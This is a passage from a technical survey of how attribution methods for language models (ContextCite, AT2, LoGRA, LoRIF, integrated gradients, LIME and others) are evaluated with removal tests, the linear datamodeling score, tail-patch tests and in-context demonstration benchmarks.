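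Even a perfect account of the interactions within a prompt would leave out what the model learned in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned a base model to learn some of the information in the context, then compared each method's ranking of the sources before and after fine-tuning. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two newer methods, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long contexts, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with retrieval of similar cases. The researchers measured agreement between the two rankings with a score that gives most weight to the top-ranked sources and equals 1 for identical rankings. On Llama-3-8B, the score was only 0.36 for AttriBoT and TracLLM, 0.42 for ContextCite and 0.43 for TokenShapley.

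Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already knows the content, because a source that supports the answer should keep its score. This criticism is fair if the score is meant to measure support, but a low score correctly reflects the source's effect if the model would give the same answer without it. Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses its prompt in general, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to what the model knew.

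A low score can mean that a source is irrelevant, or that the model had already learned its content. Trinh and colleagues adapted the scores to label each source as known from training or new in the prompt, but none of the four methods could do so reliably. Someone who deletes low-scoring documents could therefore remove the evidence that a reader needs to check the answer.

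## How does a removal test judge an attribution?

An attribution score implies a prediction about what would happen without an example. The obvious check is to take the example out and look. Removal tests vary a good deal in detail, but most of them follow these steps:

1. Score every example for a query, or for a set of queries.
2. Rank the examples by score.
3. Remove some of them, usually the top few.
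4. Run the model on the shorter prompt, or retrain it on the smaller dataset, and measure how much f changes.
5. Do the same with an equal number of examples chosen at random, and again with the lowest-ranked examples.

The random removals serve as a baseline, because removing any training examples can lower accuracy. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on 10,000 images to 78.8% accuracy. Removing a random 35% of the images and retraining lowered accuracy to 74.1%. Removing the 35% that their method ranked highest lowered it to 62.3%, so most of that 16.5-point drop came from the choice of images.

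The same test gave a very different result on a language model, Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned on 2,000 texts. The measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 25.23 with all the data, 26.80 without the top-ranked 40%, and 26.49 without a random 40%. About four fifths of the first increase therefore came from having less data. When only 10% was removed, removing the top-ranked texts did no more harm than removing random ones.

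A removal test can also remove the lowest-ranked examples. If scores can be positive or negative, the lowest ones belong to examples that worked against the answer, so removing those examples should help. If removing them does as much harm as removing the highest-ranked examples, the ranking does not separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

### Removing the top of the ranking

For prompts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the top-k log-probability drop:

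drop = log p(response, given the full prompt) − log p(response, given the prompt without the k highest-scoring sources).

Suppose that removing one method's top three sources lowers the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.2. The log probability then drops by log 4, or about 1.39. If removing another method's top three lowers the probability only to 0.4, the drop is 0.69, and the first method has found sources that mattered more to the response.

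No method can beat leave-one-out when k = 1, but its top three sources may not be the best three to remove together, because it gives low scores to sources that duplicate each other. The test result depends only on which sources are in the top k, not on their order or on how the method ranks the rest.

The drop is measured on the original response, whether or not that response was correct. People who choose demonstrations usually care about accuracy, so they can draw a removal curve instead. They remove demonstrations one at a time from the top of the ranking and measure accuracy on a set of queries after each removal. They then draw a second curve by starting from the bottom and a third by removing demonstrations in random order. If the scores measure helpfulness, accuracy should fall fastest when the top demonstrations are removed first, and hold steady or rise when the bottom ones are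 removed first. The *DETAIL* experiment that removed half of GPT-3.5's demonstrations gives one point on such a curve.

Another version leaves the demonstrations in place and gives some of them wrong labels. Accuracy should fall more when the wrong labels go to high-ranked demonstrations. This preserves the prompt's length and format, but it tests only the label's influence. A demonstration that helped by showing the model what format to use could keep most of its value with a wrong label.

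Researchers can also plant wrong labels and check how well the scores find them. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri flipped 20% of the labels in their training sets for RoBERTa and measured detection by AUC, the probability that a mislabelled example gets a more harmful score than a correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5. The test needs no retraining, and researchers know in advance which labels are wrong, but it measures how well the scores find errors rather than how well they capture influence on a particular query.

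For training data, removing the top k examples means retraining the model without them, as in the ResNet-9 and Pythia experiments. The opposite test keeps only the top-ranked examples. When Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 news texts, perplexity was 13.67. With only their method's top 20%, it was 16.84, barely better than the 17.05 from a random 20%. The two tests can give different results because the examples a model needs may still be too few or too similar to train it on their own.

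### Predicting removals across the whole ranking

Tests that remove only the top k examples leave most scores unchecked. An alternative is to pick examples regardless of score, remove them one at a time, and compute the rank correlation between their scores and the measured leave-one-out effects. This is the most direct test of whether the scores estimate what they are supposed to.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random subsets instead. For each subset, the analyst adds up the scores of the remaining examples and treats the sum as a prediction of f. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the values of f that the model produces.

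This illustration uses three examples, with scores A = 0.6, B = 0.3 and C = 0.1, and four subsets. The measured values are invented, and a higher f means the answer is more likely.

| Examples kept | Predicted f | Predicted rank | Measured f | Measured rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 |
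| A alone | 0.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

With n subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the sum is 2 and n is 4, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The one mistake is in C's score, which implies that adding C to A raises f by 0.1, when f fell from 1.5 to 1.2. Changing C's score to −0.1 would put all four subsets in the right order and give an LDS of 1.

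None of the predictions is close to the measured value, but this doesn't lower the LDS, which uses only ranks. Multiplying every score by 100 wouldn't change the LDS. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't change it either if all the subsets have the same size, so an LDS on random halves of a dataset can't show whether a typical example helps or hurts. A high LDS is therefore evidence about which subsets are better than others, not about the size of any one effect.

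The LDS also depends on whether the effects of individual examples add up. Its prediction is the sum of the examples' scores, so scores that match every leave-one-out effect exactly can still do badly if the examples interact. This makes the LDS a stricter test than single removals in one way, but it also means a low LDS doesn't necessarily show that the individual scores are wrong.

Four subsets would be far too few in practice. To compute the LDS figures on GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained five models on each, 500 in total. They averaged the outputs of the five models to reduce the randomness of training. Every query and attribution method can use the same 500 models, so additional comparisons don't require more training.

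### What retraining costs and what it found

To measure 50 leave-one-out effects, Li and colleagues trained 51 models for each of 50 seeds and averaged the results. That is 2,550 runs, compared with 500 for the LDS figures, but each run used far less compute because the full training set for this test had only 1,024 examples.

Removing one example in 1,024 has a small effect that randomness in training can easily hide, so all models with a given seed started from the same parameters and went through the same batches in the same order. The only difference was that removing an example left its batch with seven examples instead of eight.

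For each of 487 queries, they compared the order of the 50 scores with the order of the 50 measured effects. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). The scores clearly contain information about leave-one-out effects but are far from reproducing their order. Some of the shortfall may be noise left over from training, which no attribution method could predict.

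The intervals look narrow partly because they account only for the choice of queries. A different set of 50 examples might have given different correlations. Choosing the examples at random, before computing any scores, was good practice, but it meant that the most influential of the 1,024 examples for any given query had only about a 5% chance of being among the 50. The correlations therefore mostly describe how well the methods rank ordinary examples, although users mostly look at the top of the list.

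In a separate experiment on the full corpus of 232,585 blocks of text, Li and colleagues removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring blocks for each of ten queries, then retrained the model. Each query has its own ranking and so needs its own retrained models. With two methods, two ends of the ranking, four removal sizes and three seeds, the ten queries required 480 models.

The table shows the change in perplexity on the query, compared with a model trained on the full dataset. A positive number means the removal made the query harder to predict.

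| Amount removed | Highest-ranked, LoRIF | Highest-ranked, LoGRA | Lowest-ranked, LoRIF | Lowest-ranked, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 blocks | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

These effects are large. Removing the 128 blocks, less than 0.06% of the corpus, raised perplexity by almost 0.9. At the other end, the model predicted the query better after a quarter of its training data was removed.

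Each model made three passes through its data, so models with less data also took fewer training steps. The changes in the table therefore mix the effect of the ranking with the effect of shorter training, and the experiment had no random removals to separate the two. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked columns can still be compared with each other, because removals of the same size leave the same number of steps. Shorter training can't explain the gap of about 17 points between them at 25%.

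The experiment gives much less evidence about which of the two methods is better. For the highest-ranked blocks, the 95% interval for the difference between LoRIF and LoGRA excludes zero only at 25%, where it runs from 0.02 to 0.86. For the lowest-ranked blocks, LoRIF has a small but clearer advantage at 1% and above. The experiment used ten queries, so neither result deserves much weight.

### Training further instead of removing

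Removing examples and retraining is not feasible for a model that costs millions to train once, so Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch test instead. They started from the finished 8-billion-parameter model, took one more training step on a single top-ranked example with the original training settings, and measured how much the probability of the query's correct answer changed. They averaged this change over the top ten examples for each of 5,415 factual queries. When TRAK chose the examples, the extra step made the correct answer less likely on average.

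Li and colleagues sped up the procedure by taking a single training step on one batch of all the top examples, 8 for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B. They also tuned the learning rate by hand, because the original settings were designed for very large batches. Tail-patch scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

The test measures how another training step on an example would change a finished model, which can differ from the effect of training without the example. Suppose a model learned a fact from one document and now predicts that document almost perfectly. The document's gradient is close to zero, so another step on it would change the model very little, even though a model trained without the document would not have learned the fact.

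The tail-patch test measures the effect of a single training step, which gradient similarity also estimates, at least for plain gradient descent, so the test may favor methods that leave out the curvature. Results from Li and colleagues are only weak evidence of this, because the models differ as well as the measures. On GPT-2 small, LoGRA's LDS was about five times that of gradient similarity. On OLMo-3-7B, the two methods' tail-patch scores were much closer, at 0.55% for LoGRA and 0.41% for gradient similarity.

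Li and colleagues checked whether the tail-patch test agrees with retraining by comparing it with the LDS on GPT-2 small, where they could compute both. They found that most methods' scores on the two measures fell close to a straight line, and concluded that the tail-patch test can stand in for the LDS on larger models. RepSim, which compares internal representations instead of gradients, was furthest from the line. The agreement therefore supports using the tail-patch test to compare gradient methods with each other more than it supports using the test to compare them with something like keyword matching.

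Berdoz and colleagues made a more direct check of the absolute version of the test, which measures how much the probability of a text changes in either direction:

score = |p before the step − p after the step| / p before the step.

The experiments also included random examples, and the other results can't be interpreted without this baseline. On the model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, a step on 20 random examples changed the probability of a generated text by 8.9%. The examples chosen by TrackStar changed it by 10%, hardly more than chance, while those chosen by bidirectional gradient optimisation changed it by 77%. On a model trained on just 2 million tokens of old books, the change was 43% for 20 random examples and 471% for bidirectional gradient optimisation.

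They then took four texts generated by the model trained on books, removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training examples for each, and retrained the model from scratch. The largest removal was 0.6% of the training set. Removing the examples their method chose led to a higher loss on the texts than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning. Their method had also come first on the tail-patch test with 20 examples.

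Retraining also shows whether the removed examples had helped or hurt, which the absolute score ignores. If the loss rises after removal, they had helped on balance. This check makes the tail-patch test more credible, but four texts from one very small model can't establish that the test works in general, or how far to trust it on a model with billions of parameters.

### Why prompts are easier to test

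Removing examples from a prompt requires no retraining, so computing an LDS on 100 random subsets takes 100 runs of the model. The parameters and the response stay fixed, so there are no training seeds to average over, and repeating a run gives the same probability apart from rounding.

Retraining has the advantage that a single retrained model can answer every query, while a prompt test needs separate runs for each one. But those runs take so little compute that this hardly matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, while LoRIF's group-removal experiment used ten queries.

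Removals take little compute, so a method can also learn from the same kind of data that will later test it. ContextCite fits its scores to the model's outputs on random subsets of sources, and the LDS then measures how well those scores predict outputs on random subsets. AT2 comes even closer to training on the test, because the correlation that determines its coefficients is almost the LDS, computed without ranks. Gradient norms and average attention have no such fitting step, which accounts for part of their lower scores on this test.

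It is fair to fit a method to removals and then test it on removals, provided that the test uses new subsets. Someone who wants to predict the effects of removing sources should prefer such a method. But if it scores higher on the LDS than other methods, that is mainly evidence that its fit carries over to new removals. It isn't independent evidence that the method has found what the model used, and it doesn't show that gradient scores are useless for other purposes.

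One way around the problem is to judge the scores by something the fitting never used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this in their later work on AT2, using 4,000 HotpotQA questions that each came with two relevant passages and several irrelevant ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages, asked the question again, and compared the new answer with the correct one. Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with a ContextCite-style fit that used 32 removals per question. This test still removes text, but it measures the quality of a new answer, whereas AT2 and the ContextCite-style fit had learned only to predict the probability of the original answer.

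## Do summed token scores find the prompt examples that matter?

In theory, adding up token scores can misrank demonstrations, because tokens interact and longer demonstrations get more credit. Removal tests can measure how much this matters in practice. *DETAIL* reports a removal test that compares integrated gradients and LIME with methods that score whole demonstrations.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

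Each trial started from a prompt with 20 demonstrations. A method scored all of them on 20 validation items, which are labelled examples that stand in for future queries, and added up each demonstration's scores. The researchers then removed the ten demonstrations with the lowest totals and measured accuracy on 120 other queries. They ran 20 trials with Vicuna-7B on each of four datasets. The task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective in Subj, film reviews as positive or negative in SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, and news stories into one of four topics in AG News.

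For integrated gradients and LIME, a demonstration's score was the sum of its tokens' scores. The researchers also tested attention weights. Besides DETAIL, four of the methods score a demonstration as a unit:

- a datamodel-style regression like Chang and Jia's
- Nguyen and Wong's in-context influence
- a method by Vinay, Van and Wu that trains a small classifier on the demonstrations' embeddings and computes influence on that classifier
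- text similarity according to a separate language model, which never consults Vicuna-7B

The table gives accuracy after the removal, with standard errors, and the range of scoring times across the four datasets on one L40 GPU.

| Method | Unit | Subj | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | AG News | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETAIL | Demonstration | 0.747 ± 0.026 | 0.607 ± 0.021 | 0.555 ± 0.019 | 0.412 ± 0.014 | 5–10 |
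| Integrated gradients | Token | 0.658 ± 0.022 | 0.458 ± 0.021 | 0.442 ± 0.021 | 0.351 ± 0.017 | 458–1,208 |
| LIME | Token | 0.665 ± 0.024 | 0.476 ± 0.019 | 0.435 ± 0.014 | 0.368 ± 0.017 | 245–599 |
| Attention | Token | 0.627 ± 0.020 | 0.460 ± 0.026 | 0.488 ± 0.020 | 0.350 ± 0.014 | 25–138 |
| Datamodel | Demonstration | 0.658 ± 0.026 | 0.477 ± 0.025 | 0.484 ± 0.019 | 0.373 ± 0.013 | 713–997 |
| In-context influence | Demonstration | 0.583 ± 0.028 | 0.513 ± 0.019 | 0.520 ± 0.022 | 0.392 ± 0.014 | 54–122 |
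| Small classifier | Demonstration | 0.556 ± 0.014 | 0.493 ± 0.013 | 0.498 ± 0.017 | 0.361 ± 0.018 | 7–11 |
| Text similarity | Demonstration | 0.671 ± 0.024 | 0.460 ± 0.024 | 0.435 ± 0.013 | 0.355 ± 0.016 | 3 |
| Random removal | None | 0.654 ± 0.025 | 0.469 ± 0.022 | 0.457 ± 0.022 | 0.379 ± 0.017 | – |

Integrated gradients and LIME did about as well as random removal on every dataset. Averaged over the four datasets, integrated gradients ended 1.2 percentage points below random removal, with a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. That much noise could obscure a small benefit, but not a gain as large as DETAIL's average of 9 points.

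DETAIL's lead is much less certain on AG News, where it beat random removal by 3.3 points, about one and a half standard errors. An appendix lists 0.416 on that dataset for the small-classifier method, which would put it level with DETAIL. The main comparison lists 0.361 for the same method, apparently with the same settings.

Some of LIME's failure may come from a poor fit, because it probably used far fewer samples than its default of 5,000 on prompts with hundreds of words. On Subj, it took 393 seconds for 20 validation items, or about 20 seconds each, and the researchers ran one input at a time. With 5,000 samples per item, each run would have had to take about 4 milliseconds. DETAIL needed about a quarter of a second per item for a single run of the model and a small regression.

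### Is the token level to blame?

DETAIL's average accuracy over the four datasets was 0.580, well above every other method, whether it scored tokens or whole demonstrations. Integrated gradients averaged 0.477, attention 0.481 and LIME 0.486, while the other four demonstration-level methods ranged from 0.477 to 0.502. Random removal averaged 0.490, and on Subj it did better than two of the demonstration-level methods, in-context influence and the small classifier. *DETAIL* suggests that integrated gradients and LIME did badly because they were made for tokens and generalise poorly to demonstrations. If that were the main reason, the other demonstration-level methods should have done clearly better than the token-level ones.

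Some of the methods compared with the token-level ones may have had very little data, so the comparison doesn't vindicate the token-level methods. *DETAIL* gives the datamodel's settings as M = 10 and K = 4. If these stand for ten prompts of four demonstrations, each of the 20 demonstrations appeared in two prompts on average, and ten prompts are too few to estimate 20 coefficients reliably. Nguyen and Wong had each example appear in about 30 prompts. On that reading, the datamodel's 0.658 on Subj is weak evidence about how well a regression fitted on enough prompts could do.

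Wrong labels may explain more of DETAIL's lead than the choice of unit does. In a closely related experiment, the researchers gave five of the 20 demonstrations wrong labels. The comparison doesn't specify whether they did so again, but its low accuracies suggest it. In the reordering experiment, Vicuna-7B's accuracy on SST-2 with 20 randomly ordered demonstrations was 0.665 when all labels were correct, 0.607 with three wrong and 0.487 with six wrong. Random removal in the comparison gave 0.469, which is below the 0.5 that guessing between two labels would give. (Having only ten demonstrations left could also lower accuracy, so this isn't proof.)

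If five labels were wrong, random removal would leave two or three of them in the prompt on average, while a method that found all five would leave none. DETAIL is well suited to finding them because its regression compares each demonstration's label with the labels of similar demonstrations. Token scores can reveal a wrong label only through its effect on the model. The label's score is negative if it lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, but there is little to detect if one bad label among 20 hardly affects the model.

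One variant appears to apply the same regression to text embeddings from a separate model, with no information from inside Vicuna-7B, so its scores give some indication of how much of DETAIL's advantage comes from the formula alone. It achieved most of DETAIL's gain over random removal on AG News (with a score of 0.408) and about half on Rotten Tomatoes (0.510), but was hardly better than random on Subj (0.665) and SST-2 (0.475). Vicuna-7B's internal vectors therefore seem to matter a great deal on Subj and SST-2 and less on the other two datasets.

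The comparison also measures how useful each demonstration is on 120 new queries, rather than whether it caused a particular output. A method could therefore correctly identify what influenced every validation answer and still choose the wrong demonstrations to keep.

*DETAIL* reports a test on single queries. The researchers scored 20 demonstrations for one query, using its correct label, and then removed ten. With Llama-2-7B on AG News, accuracy was 0.525 after they removed the ten lowest-scoring demonstrations, 0.360 after ten random ones, and 0.145 after the ten highest-scoring. These gaps are far larger than the 3.3 points on new queries, though that test used a different model. The single-query test didn't include integrated gradients or LIME, so it provides no evidence on whether summed scores from those methods identify what caused a single answer.

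### Prompts with one deciding demonstration

In *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested input attributions on single answers, using prompts designed so that one demonstration matters. The final version appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2025 under a shorter title, with "Explain" in place of "Interpret".

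In one of their tasks, most demonstrations turn two letters into four, such as "aa" into "aaaa", which fits both adding two letters and doubling. One demonstration turns "vvv" into "vvvvv", which fits only adding two. The query is "i", so the right answer is "iii", and a model that doubled would answer "ii". An attribution method succeeds if it gives the "vvv" demonstration the highest score.

Five tasks have this form:

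| Task | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Output the token at a fixed position | Output the token that differs from the rest |
| Add-or-multiply | Multiply the number of tokens | Add a fixed number of tokens |
| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing" | True if the first word is "The" |
| Title | True if the sentence has an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case |

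In the sixth task, associative recall, each demonstration pairs a key with a value, and the query repeats one of the keys. The method has to find the demonstration with that key.

Ye and colleagues wrote 200 questions for each task, with prompts of 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. Each rule was right in half of the questions, and the deciding demonstration could be anywhere in the prompt. With ten demonstrations, guessing would find it 10% of the time. They scored the attribution methods only on questions the model had answered correctly.

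They used six models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the models on separate examples of each task to make sure the models could use the deciding demonstration. With demonstrations, the fine-tuned models answered at least 94% of the questions correctly in every case but one (Gemma-2-9B, at 85.5% on linear-or-distinct). The methods ranked similarly on the models without fine-tuning, though their scores were low on verb-object, tense-article and title.

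In most cases, erasing whole demonstrations found the deciding one more often than the other methods did. Among the gradient-based methods, the gradient norm did best on five of the six tasks, and integrated gradients did worst on all six. Choosing the demonstration with the fewest character edits from the query and its answer did poorly, so surface resemblance isn't enough to solve these tasks. Ye and colleagues left LIME for future work, so the evidence against it here comes from the comparison in *DETAIL*.

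The gradient norm's good result may not carry over to choosing which demonstrations to keep, because the norm has no sign.

#### Larger models and longer prompts

The gradient-based methods tended to do worse as the Gemma-2 models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Asking the model which demonstration was most helpful worked better as the models grew. But the question included the correct answer, so a larger model could have worked out which demonstration supports it without access to what caused its own answer. The improvement is therefore better evidence that larger models understand the tasks than that they report their own reasoning accurately.

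Adding more demonstrations had the opposite effect. On Gemma-2-2B, the gradient-based methods held steady or improved as the prompt grew, even though a random guess became less likely to be right. The model's own choices, however, got steadily worse.

Computing limits kept integrated gradients out of this test with longer prompts. Memory is also a problem. *ICE* (2026), a framework that tests explanations by intervening on the input, used integrated gradients only on encoder models, which read text but don't generate it. It left the method out for language models with 7 billion parameters or more.

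### What changing the aggregation rule did

Ye and colleagues tried two alternatives to summing token scores, the maximum and averaged embeddings. Both gave much the same pattern as the sum, except for input times gradient with averaged embeddings on the title task. This suggests that summing many token scores was not what made the gradient-based methods do poorly.

This counts against aggregation as the only cause, but the demonstrations within each of these tasks are short and similar in length, so length can hardly distort their ranking. Film reviews and news stories vary much more in length, so summing token scores could still distort the rankings on the datasets in *DETAIL*.

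Ye and colleagues also ran a test in which the parts of the input probably did differ in length. The model first wrote out its reasoning, and they measured what share of the total score went to that text rather than to the demonstrations. With integrated gradients, the reasoning received 43% under the sum and 7.5% under the maximum. With the gradient norm, it received 35% and 19%. These large gaps are what one would expect if a long passage gains credit token by token.

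The success of erasure doesn't isolate the effect of scoring whole demonstrations either. Erasing a demonstration differs from summing gradients both in treating the demonstration as a unit and in removing input instead of measuring a slope. Erasing one token at a time and adding up the results would separate these effects, but Ye and colleagues erased only whole demonstrations.

### Why integrated gradients came last

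The comparison put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. The main results for erasure, the gradient norm and input times gradient use a contrastive score, which measures how much a demonstration favours the right answer over the rival. The integrated gradients score measures only how much a demonstration contributes to the probability of the right answer.

In tasks with two plausible rules, the choice of score can change which demonstration ranks higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that an ambiguous demonstration raises the probability of both "iii" and "ii" by 0.10 because it shows the model what an answer looks like, while the deciding demonstration moves 0.08 of probability from "ii" to "iii". The ambiguous demonstration scores higher on the probability of "iii" alone (0.10 against 0.08), but the deciding demonstration scores higher on the difference between the two probabilities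 (0.16 against 0).

The missing contrast can't fully explain the results, because input times gradient included the contrast and still did no better than the simpler gradient norm. Ye and colleagues suggest that multiplying by the embedding makes the score depend on the embedding's size, which mostly reflects general facts about a word, such as how common it is. Those facts aren't useful in tasks made of letters, numbers and random words.

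For integrated gradients, they suggest that the problem is instead the path from the all-zero baseline to the real prompt. In a model trained only to judge sentiment, the path to the embedding of "excellent" might pass through points that resemble "okay" and "good", so every slope along it still concerns sentiment. But in a prompt, the demonstrations define the task. Halfway along the path, the embeddings of every demonstration are halved, so the model may be responding to a different task or to none, and the slopes there would have little to do with the answer being explained.

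This explanation is plausible and fits the better result of the gradient norm, which uses only the slope at the real prompt. Ye and colleagues offer it as a conjecture and don't test it.

If they are right, the ordinary method goes wrong because it weakens all the demonstrations together, not because it sums token scores. Suppose the path moved only one demonstration from zero to full strength and kept the others at full strength. By completeness, its summed token scores would equal the exact effect of setting that demonstration's embeddings to zero. Two runs of the model would give the same number directly, but this case shows that summing token scores can measure a demonstration's effect exactly.

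### When the model didn't need the deciding demonstration

Erasure also missed the deciding demonstration fairly often, even though the models answered correctly. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed that demonstration and checked Gemma-2-2B's answers. With only ambiguous demonstrations left, a model with no preference between the rules should follow each one half the time, but Gemma-2-2B usually preferred one. The table gives its accuracy after the removal for each correct rule.

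| Task | Accuracy when rule A is right | Accuracy when rule B is right | Did erasure work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | No |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | Yes |
| Verb-object | 100.0% | 0.0% | No |
| Tense-article | 98.0% | 2.0% | No |
| Title | 68.5% | 31.5% | No |

In the verb-object task, the model always defaulted to the verb rule. When that rule was right, the model answered correctly with or without the deciding demonstration, so erasing it changed little. If erasure always found the deciding demonstration when the object rule was right, and picked one of the ten at random when the verb rule was right, it would succeed on 55% of the questions. The real figure could be higher, since removing the demonstration might slightly lower the answer's probability without changing the answer.

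A preference for one rule doesn't fully explain when erasure works. The preference was about as strong in the title task as in the add-or-multiply task, but erasure worked only in add-or-multiply.

Whether these misses are errors depends on what the score is for. Ye and colleagues treat them as a limitation because only the deciding demonstration shows which rule is right. But if the model would have given the same answer without it, a low leave-one-out effect is correct. A method that always ranked the deciding demonstration first would do perfectly on this benchmark, even though the model sometimes didn't need that demonstration.

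Across three models, *ICE* found no correlation between how faithful an explanation was to the model and how well it matched the reasons people gave. The benchmark's deciding demonstration also reflects a person's view of what should matter, although fine-tuning the models to use it brings the two standards closer together.

The gradient-based methods' low scores are ambiguous in the same way. Some of their misses may be on questions where the model fell back on its preferred rule, and in those cases a miss could be correct. But this can't explain why they scored lower than erasure, which was tested on the same questions.

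### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Ye and colleagues tested this case with a chat version of Gemma-2-27B on add-or-multiply. They attributed only the final answer and ignored any score assigned to the reasoning when ranking the demonstrations. The table gives the results for summed scores. "Top 1" is how often the deciding demonstration ranked first, and "top 2" is how often it ranked first or second.

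| Method | Top 1 | Top 2 | Share of score on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input times gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |
| Guessing among ten | 10% | 20% | – |

Every method scored close to chance on the first measure. Erasure, the best method without written reasoning, scored slightly below chance on the second. Ye and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm keeps its lead. This is true for the top two but not for the top one, where input times gradient did better. With the maximum instead of the sum, the gradient norm led on both, at 14.5% and 33.3%.

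These results are poor, but the question was probably the wrong one. Once the model has written that the rule is to add two, it can produce the answer from that sentence and the query alone. Erasing the deciding demonstration then changes little because the model has already written down the rule it took from it. Erasure attributed 82% to the reasoning, which is a reasonable description of the last step.

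If we took that share as a sign that the prompt hardly mattered, we would be making the mistake that Nguyen warns about. He notes that CAGE, a 2025 method, starts from a similar objection, that methods for attributing outputs to context ignore the influence that generated tokens pass on to later ones.

To find out which demonstration taught the model the rule, the analyst could instead attribute the whole generated text, including the reasoning, to the prompt alone. A matching removal test would erase demonstrations and measure the probability of that whole original text. The table shows that applying these methods to the final answer alone gives nearly useless rankings. Because Ye and colleagues tried neither alternative, it doesn't show that attribution to demonstrations fails for models that reason in writing.

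### A contrary finding on integrated gradients

Datta, Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, an ICLR 2025 workshop paper. They report that integrated gradients scores reliably capture how much individual demonstrations influence a model's predictions. They also find that later demonstrations generally get higher scores, in line with results from methods that don't use gradients.

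The three studies judge integrated gradients by different criteria. Datta and colleagues test whether the scores reflect influence, Ye and colleagues test whether one particular demonstration scores highest, and *DETAIL* tests whether the scores pick demonstrations that help on new queries. A method can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose four demonstrations have true effects of 0.30, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.01, and a method scores them 0.25, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01. The rank correlation is high, at 0.8, but the method ranks the wrong demonstration first.

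Position might reconcile Datta and colleagues' findings with the near-random result in *DETAIL*. If later demonstrations influence the model more, scores that rise towards the end of the prompt are faithful to the model. But in a prompt with randomly ordered demonstrations, position is unrelated to quality, so a method whose scores mostly reflected position would remove mostly early demonstrations, good and bad alike, and do about as well as random removal. Its scores would correctly describe influence in the original prompt but wouldn't help decide which demonstrations to keep. This is only a guess, since *DETAIL* doesn't report the positions of the removed demonstrations.

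A preference for later positions could also be an error of the method. Ye and colleagues placed the deciding demonstration at random, so a perfect method would have ranked each position first about equally often. On some tasks, every method except input times gradient favoured demonstrations near the beginning or the end. Ye and colleagues point out that language models are known to have similar biases, so the methods may have been detecting a real bias in the model rather than the deciding demonstration.

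Other kinds of evidence for integrated gradients wouldn't settle the dispute. Nguyen reports that completeness and removal tests can give different results, so scores that add up to the right total may still fail a test that removes the top-ranked inputs. Datta and colleagues add that the method works better on some prompt formats than others, which makes it harder to apply results from one set of prompts to another.

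A more direct check would score the same demonstrations in several random orders and average each demonstration's scores, which cancels most of the effect of position. If integrated gradients then beat random removal on the datasets in *DETAIL*, position was hiding a useful signal. If it still did no better, the cause would be something else, perhaps the path from the all-zero baseline. The check would be slow, because scoring a single order took 458 to 1,208 seconds.

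## What happens when token scores are averaged over a training document?

After scoring a prompt's tokens with integrated gradients or LIME, an analyst still has to choose how to aggregate the scores. In gradient methods for training examples, a document's influence score is already a sum of token scores, because its gradient is a sum of contributions from its token positions.

To see why, take one linear layer with weights W. At position t it receives a list of numbers a_t and outputs h_t = W·a_t. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient of the document's loss L(d) adds up over positions:

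∇_W L(d) = Σ_t (∂L(d)/∂h_t) a_tᵀ.

Let g_t be the term for position t, collected over all such layers. The other two factors in the influence formula, the query's gradient and the inverse curvature, are the same for every position, so the score splits up in the same way:

score of d = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d) = Σ_t ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_t.

Each term on the right is a token score.

### Why a token score isn't the effect of deleting the token

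The term for a position also depends on the rest of the document. The values in a_t reflect earlier tokens, and the gradient ∂L(d)/∂h_t reflects the predictions of later tokens that draw on position t. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* gives the example of a model that gathers information at punctuation marks. In such a model, a full stop could get a high score even if deleting some other token would matter more.

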